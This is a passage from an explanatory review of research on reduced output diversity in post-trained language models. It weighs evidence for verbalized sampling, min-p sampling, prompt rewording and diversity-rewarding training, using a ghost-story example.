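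| Mixed causes, as in the example | 4% ghosts | Every stage, mostly SFT | 5% in pretraining text, 30% in SFT answers | About 52% choose ghosts | Falls to 10% or 40%, depending on the change |

In practice, the causes are probably mixed, and pretraining text can be one of them even if the stereotyped output is rare in the base model. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied tasks that call for random answers and found that an answer favoured by one family's base model predicted which answer another family's aligned model collapsed to. So if a base model writes ghost stories even slightly more often than other genres, that small difference may determine which genre later training amplifies.

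### Closed models

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a closed model because they can't sample its base model or checkpoints, search its training data, use its reward model or repeat its training. Providers also usually reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes.

Outsiders can still sample the finished model, compare successive releases and ask people to judge matched stories. They can also use public reward models in place of the developer's own, though these may have different biases. Some companies sell fine-tuning, so an outsider could check whether fine-tuning on a few thousand varied human stories broadens the model's range. These tests can show that readers prefer ghost stories or that the model can learn to vary its genres, but not which stage of the developer's training produced the 60%.

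### Verbalized sampling

The results of attempts to fix the problem also provide evidence. The best-known fix that needs no retraining is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their theory of typicality bias. The user asks the model for several stories instead of one, with a probability stated for each, and then the user or a program picks one. The user can also ask only for unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

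Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. A request for one joke therefore gets the most typical joke, but they expect a request for jokes with their probabilities to produce something close to the whole distribution the model learned in pretraining.

On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting, measured by embeddings. In a test on poems using checkpoints of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, the diversity score with ordinary prompts fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at around 30%, so after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompts. These percentages come from one model and one task.

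For stories, the drop in quality varied between models. GPT-4.1's diversity score rose from 19.0 to 29.2, while an automated judge's quality score fell from 59.7 to 54.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's diversity score rose from 23.6 to 35.2 with almost no loss of quality.

It's less clear that the probabilities cause the improvement. Asking GPT-4.1 for a list of stories, without probabilities, raised its diversity to 27.8, most of the way to the 29.2 it reached with verbalized sampling, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the list gave only about a third of the gain. When people rated how different pairs of outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4, lists of jokes scored almost as high as verbalized sampling (2.93 compared with 3.01). Lists of stories scored 2.76, about the same as ordinary prompting (2.74) and below verbalized sampling (3.06).

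*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original verbalized prompt covered 78% of the correct answers, compared with 93% for the plain request. Most of that gap seems to come from where the instructions were placed, because coverage was nearly equal when both kinds of request were in the system prompt, which sets general instructions for a conversation. So for short answers, much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list, while the evidence for stories is mixed.

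### The US-states test

To find out whether the stated probabilities reflect the pretraining text, Zhang and colleagues asked two models to list every possible answer to "Name a US state" with its probability, and averaged ten trials. They compared the averages with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

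| Method | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for one state, 500 times | 16.16 | 14.89 |
| Asking for a list of all the states | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Asking for all the states with probabilities | 0.122 | 0.132 |

The difference between 16 and 0.12 is not very informative, because KL divergence is infinite if the model never names a state that appears in the corpus. The figures in the first row presumably depend on the tiny probability the researchers used in place of zero. It is fairer to compare 0.12 with 0.438, the score for giving all 50 states equal probability. The stated probabilities scored about 70% lower than that.

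Even this doesn't show that the models' answers reflected learned word frequencies. California and Texas have large populations and are mentioned often, so a model could get close by ranking the states by size or fame. A better test would use states whose names appear often on the web for other reasons, such as Washington, which is also the capital and a president, and Georgia, which is also a country. If a model's probabilities for those states were inflated in the same way as the corpus counts, that would be good evidence that it was drawing on the text.

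RedPajama is also only a stand-in for the models' actual training data, and the count includes every mention of a state, not just answers to "Name a US state". The team calls the test a proof of concept. In a larger experiment with 40 questions, they measured the answers the models gave instead of the probabilities the models stated. The average divergence was 14.4 for ordinary prompts, 4.3 for lists and 3.5 for verbalized sampling, so most of the improvement came with the list.

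### Does the base distribution survive?

The strongest claim for verbalized sampling is that it recovers the base model's distribution, which post-training has hidden but not destroyed. Several studies find that models describe distributions better than they sample from them. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose option A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly answered 70 and 30, but the prompt had stated those numbers, so the model only had to repeat them.

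Their survey test is harder, because the prompt didn't contain the answers. On 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's stated distributions had an average error of 0.22 against real American responses, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that stated distributions tended to match human behaviour better than repeated sampling. These results show that the models contain some information about how people vary. But that information could have come from published polls, and neither study compared a model's stated distributions with the output of its own base model.

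The same model can also give very different distributions depending on how the question is asked. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked a Llama model about destinations for flights from one airport, both by having it state a distribution and by having it repeatedly choose a single destination. The two resulting distributions had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.61 to 0.64, where zero means identical. The paper treats the stated distribution as the model's beliefs and the single choices as its best guess, but the figures alone would also fit a model with no single underlying distribution.

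If verbalized sampling cut the ghost-story model's share of ghosts from 60% to 20%, every explanation in the table could account for the drop. Lists of story ideas usually contain different kinds of story, so even a model that only imitated its training text would probably vary its genres when asked for five ideas. The success of verbalized sampling doesn't specifically support typicality bias either. The method also made simulated dice rolls much closer to random, and it's hard to see how raters' taste for familiar prose could have made models favour a 4.

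The remedy does rule out the idea that post-training has erased the alternatives. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) supports this too, finding that without the chat template, models compared time to mirrors, architects and shadows as well as rivers. But recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity doesn't mean recovering 66.8% of its distribution, since two models can be equally varied and have no genres in common. A direct test would compare each genre's share. If 4% of the base model's stories are ghost stories, 20% are romances and 15% are crime stories, the verbalized stories should have roughly the same shares.

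### Min-p sampling and rewording the prompt

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tried a different remedy, min-p sampling, which removes tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. At a setting of 0.1, if the top token has a probability of 50%, it discards every token below 5%. This is meant to let users raise the temperature without getting nonsense. With min-p, 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. The original version of the paper concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

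Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, isn't evidence about other changes at the time of use, and that Jiang and colleagues didn't show that any change to training would work better. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity. Members of the team had earlier reanalyzed human ratings collected by the method's inventors and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues, however, report that higher min-p settings made poems more varied, which is surprising because a higher setting removes more tokens. The evidence on min-p therefore conflicts, but the first objection holds whether or not min-p increases diversity.

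Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" on 12 topics and 15 models. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another told the model to think of what most language models would write and write something else. Each rewording beat the original in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and embedding measures. The most effective rewording began by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

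The gain in the variety of ideas was much less certain. Among responses that a language model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of responses that the model couldn't classify roughly doubled. A prompt asking for a startling story might therefore make ghost stories stranger without making them less common. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the responses.

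Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 results that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but those results don't contradict the gains from prompting, because they tested only skipping the written reasoning, not asking for several answers or rewording the prompts. Their conclusion is right in a narrower sense, because a new prompt doesn't change the weights, and the next person who types "write a story" will still get a ghost 60% of the time. A developer could avoid this by adding the instruction to every conversation, if the loss of quality were small enough.

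### Training for variety

Since ordinary preference training doesn't reward variety, one obvious remedy is to add a reward for it. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, first trained a base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding back 60% of the weight difference between the ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base. In a second phase, they used reinforcement learning to reward differences in genre, tone, style and names among ten stories per prompt. A story could earn this reward only if it passed basic quality checks.

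The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B alongside two earlier methods that the researchers trained on their own data. Diversified DPO (DDPO) adapts preference training to favour unusual responses, and diversity quality optimization (DQO) rewards responses that are far apart in an embedding. Genre coverage is the average share of nine genres that appears in ten stories.

| Model | Genre coverage | Average distance between stories | Basic quality |
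|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.922 |
| DQO | 0.226 | 0.135 | 0.983 |
| DDPO | 0.341 | 0.236 | 0.534 |
| New method | 0.382 | 0.226 | 0.990 |

The new method raised the number of genres in ten stories from about 1.9 to 3.4. The distance between stories rose from 42% to 76% of the distance between human stories written for the same prompts. A Gemma model improved less, from 2.0 genres to 2.8. The quality score covers whether a story is coherent, complete, relevant and free of comments to the user, so it can't show whether the stories became duller or better.

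Human judges rated the new method's stories 4.02 out of 5 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. DQO matched it on quality but scored only 2.82 for diversity. DDPO scored 1.79 for quality and 2.95 for diversity. The judges didn't rate the original model's stories, so the new method could still have lowered literary quality. DDPO's scores may understate how well it can work, because fewer than 2% of its stories were complete, which suggests that something went wrong in this training run.

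A reward for variety would probably reduce the ghost stories whatever had caused them, so its success would be weak evidence about the cause. Comparing versions of the model is more useful. Applying the reward directly to the original model raised genre coverage only from 0.210 to 0.250. The gain was larger when Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added fiction, which they think gave the model a wider range of stories for the reward to work on. But their method also left out 40% of the instruction-tuning changes, and variety fell as they restored more of them. Either the fiction or the weaker instruction tuning could therefore explain the larger gain. Researchers could test this by leaving out the same 40% without adding fiction, then training with the same reward.
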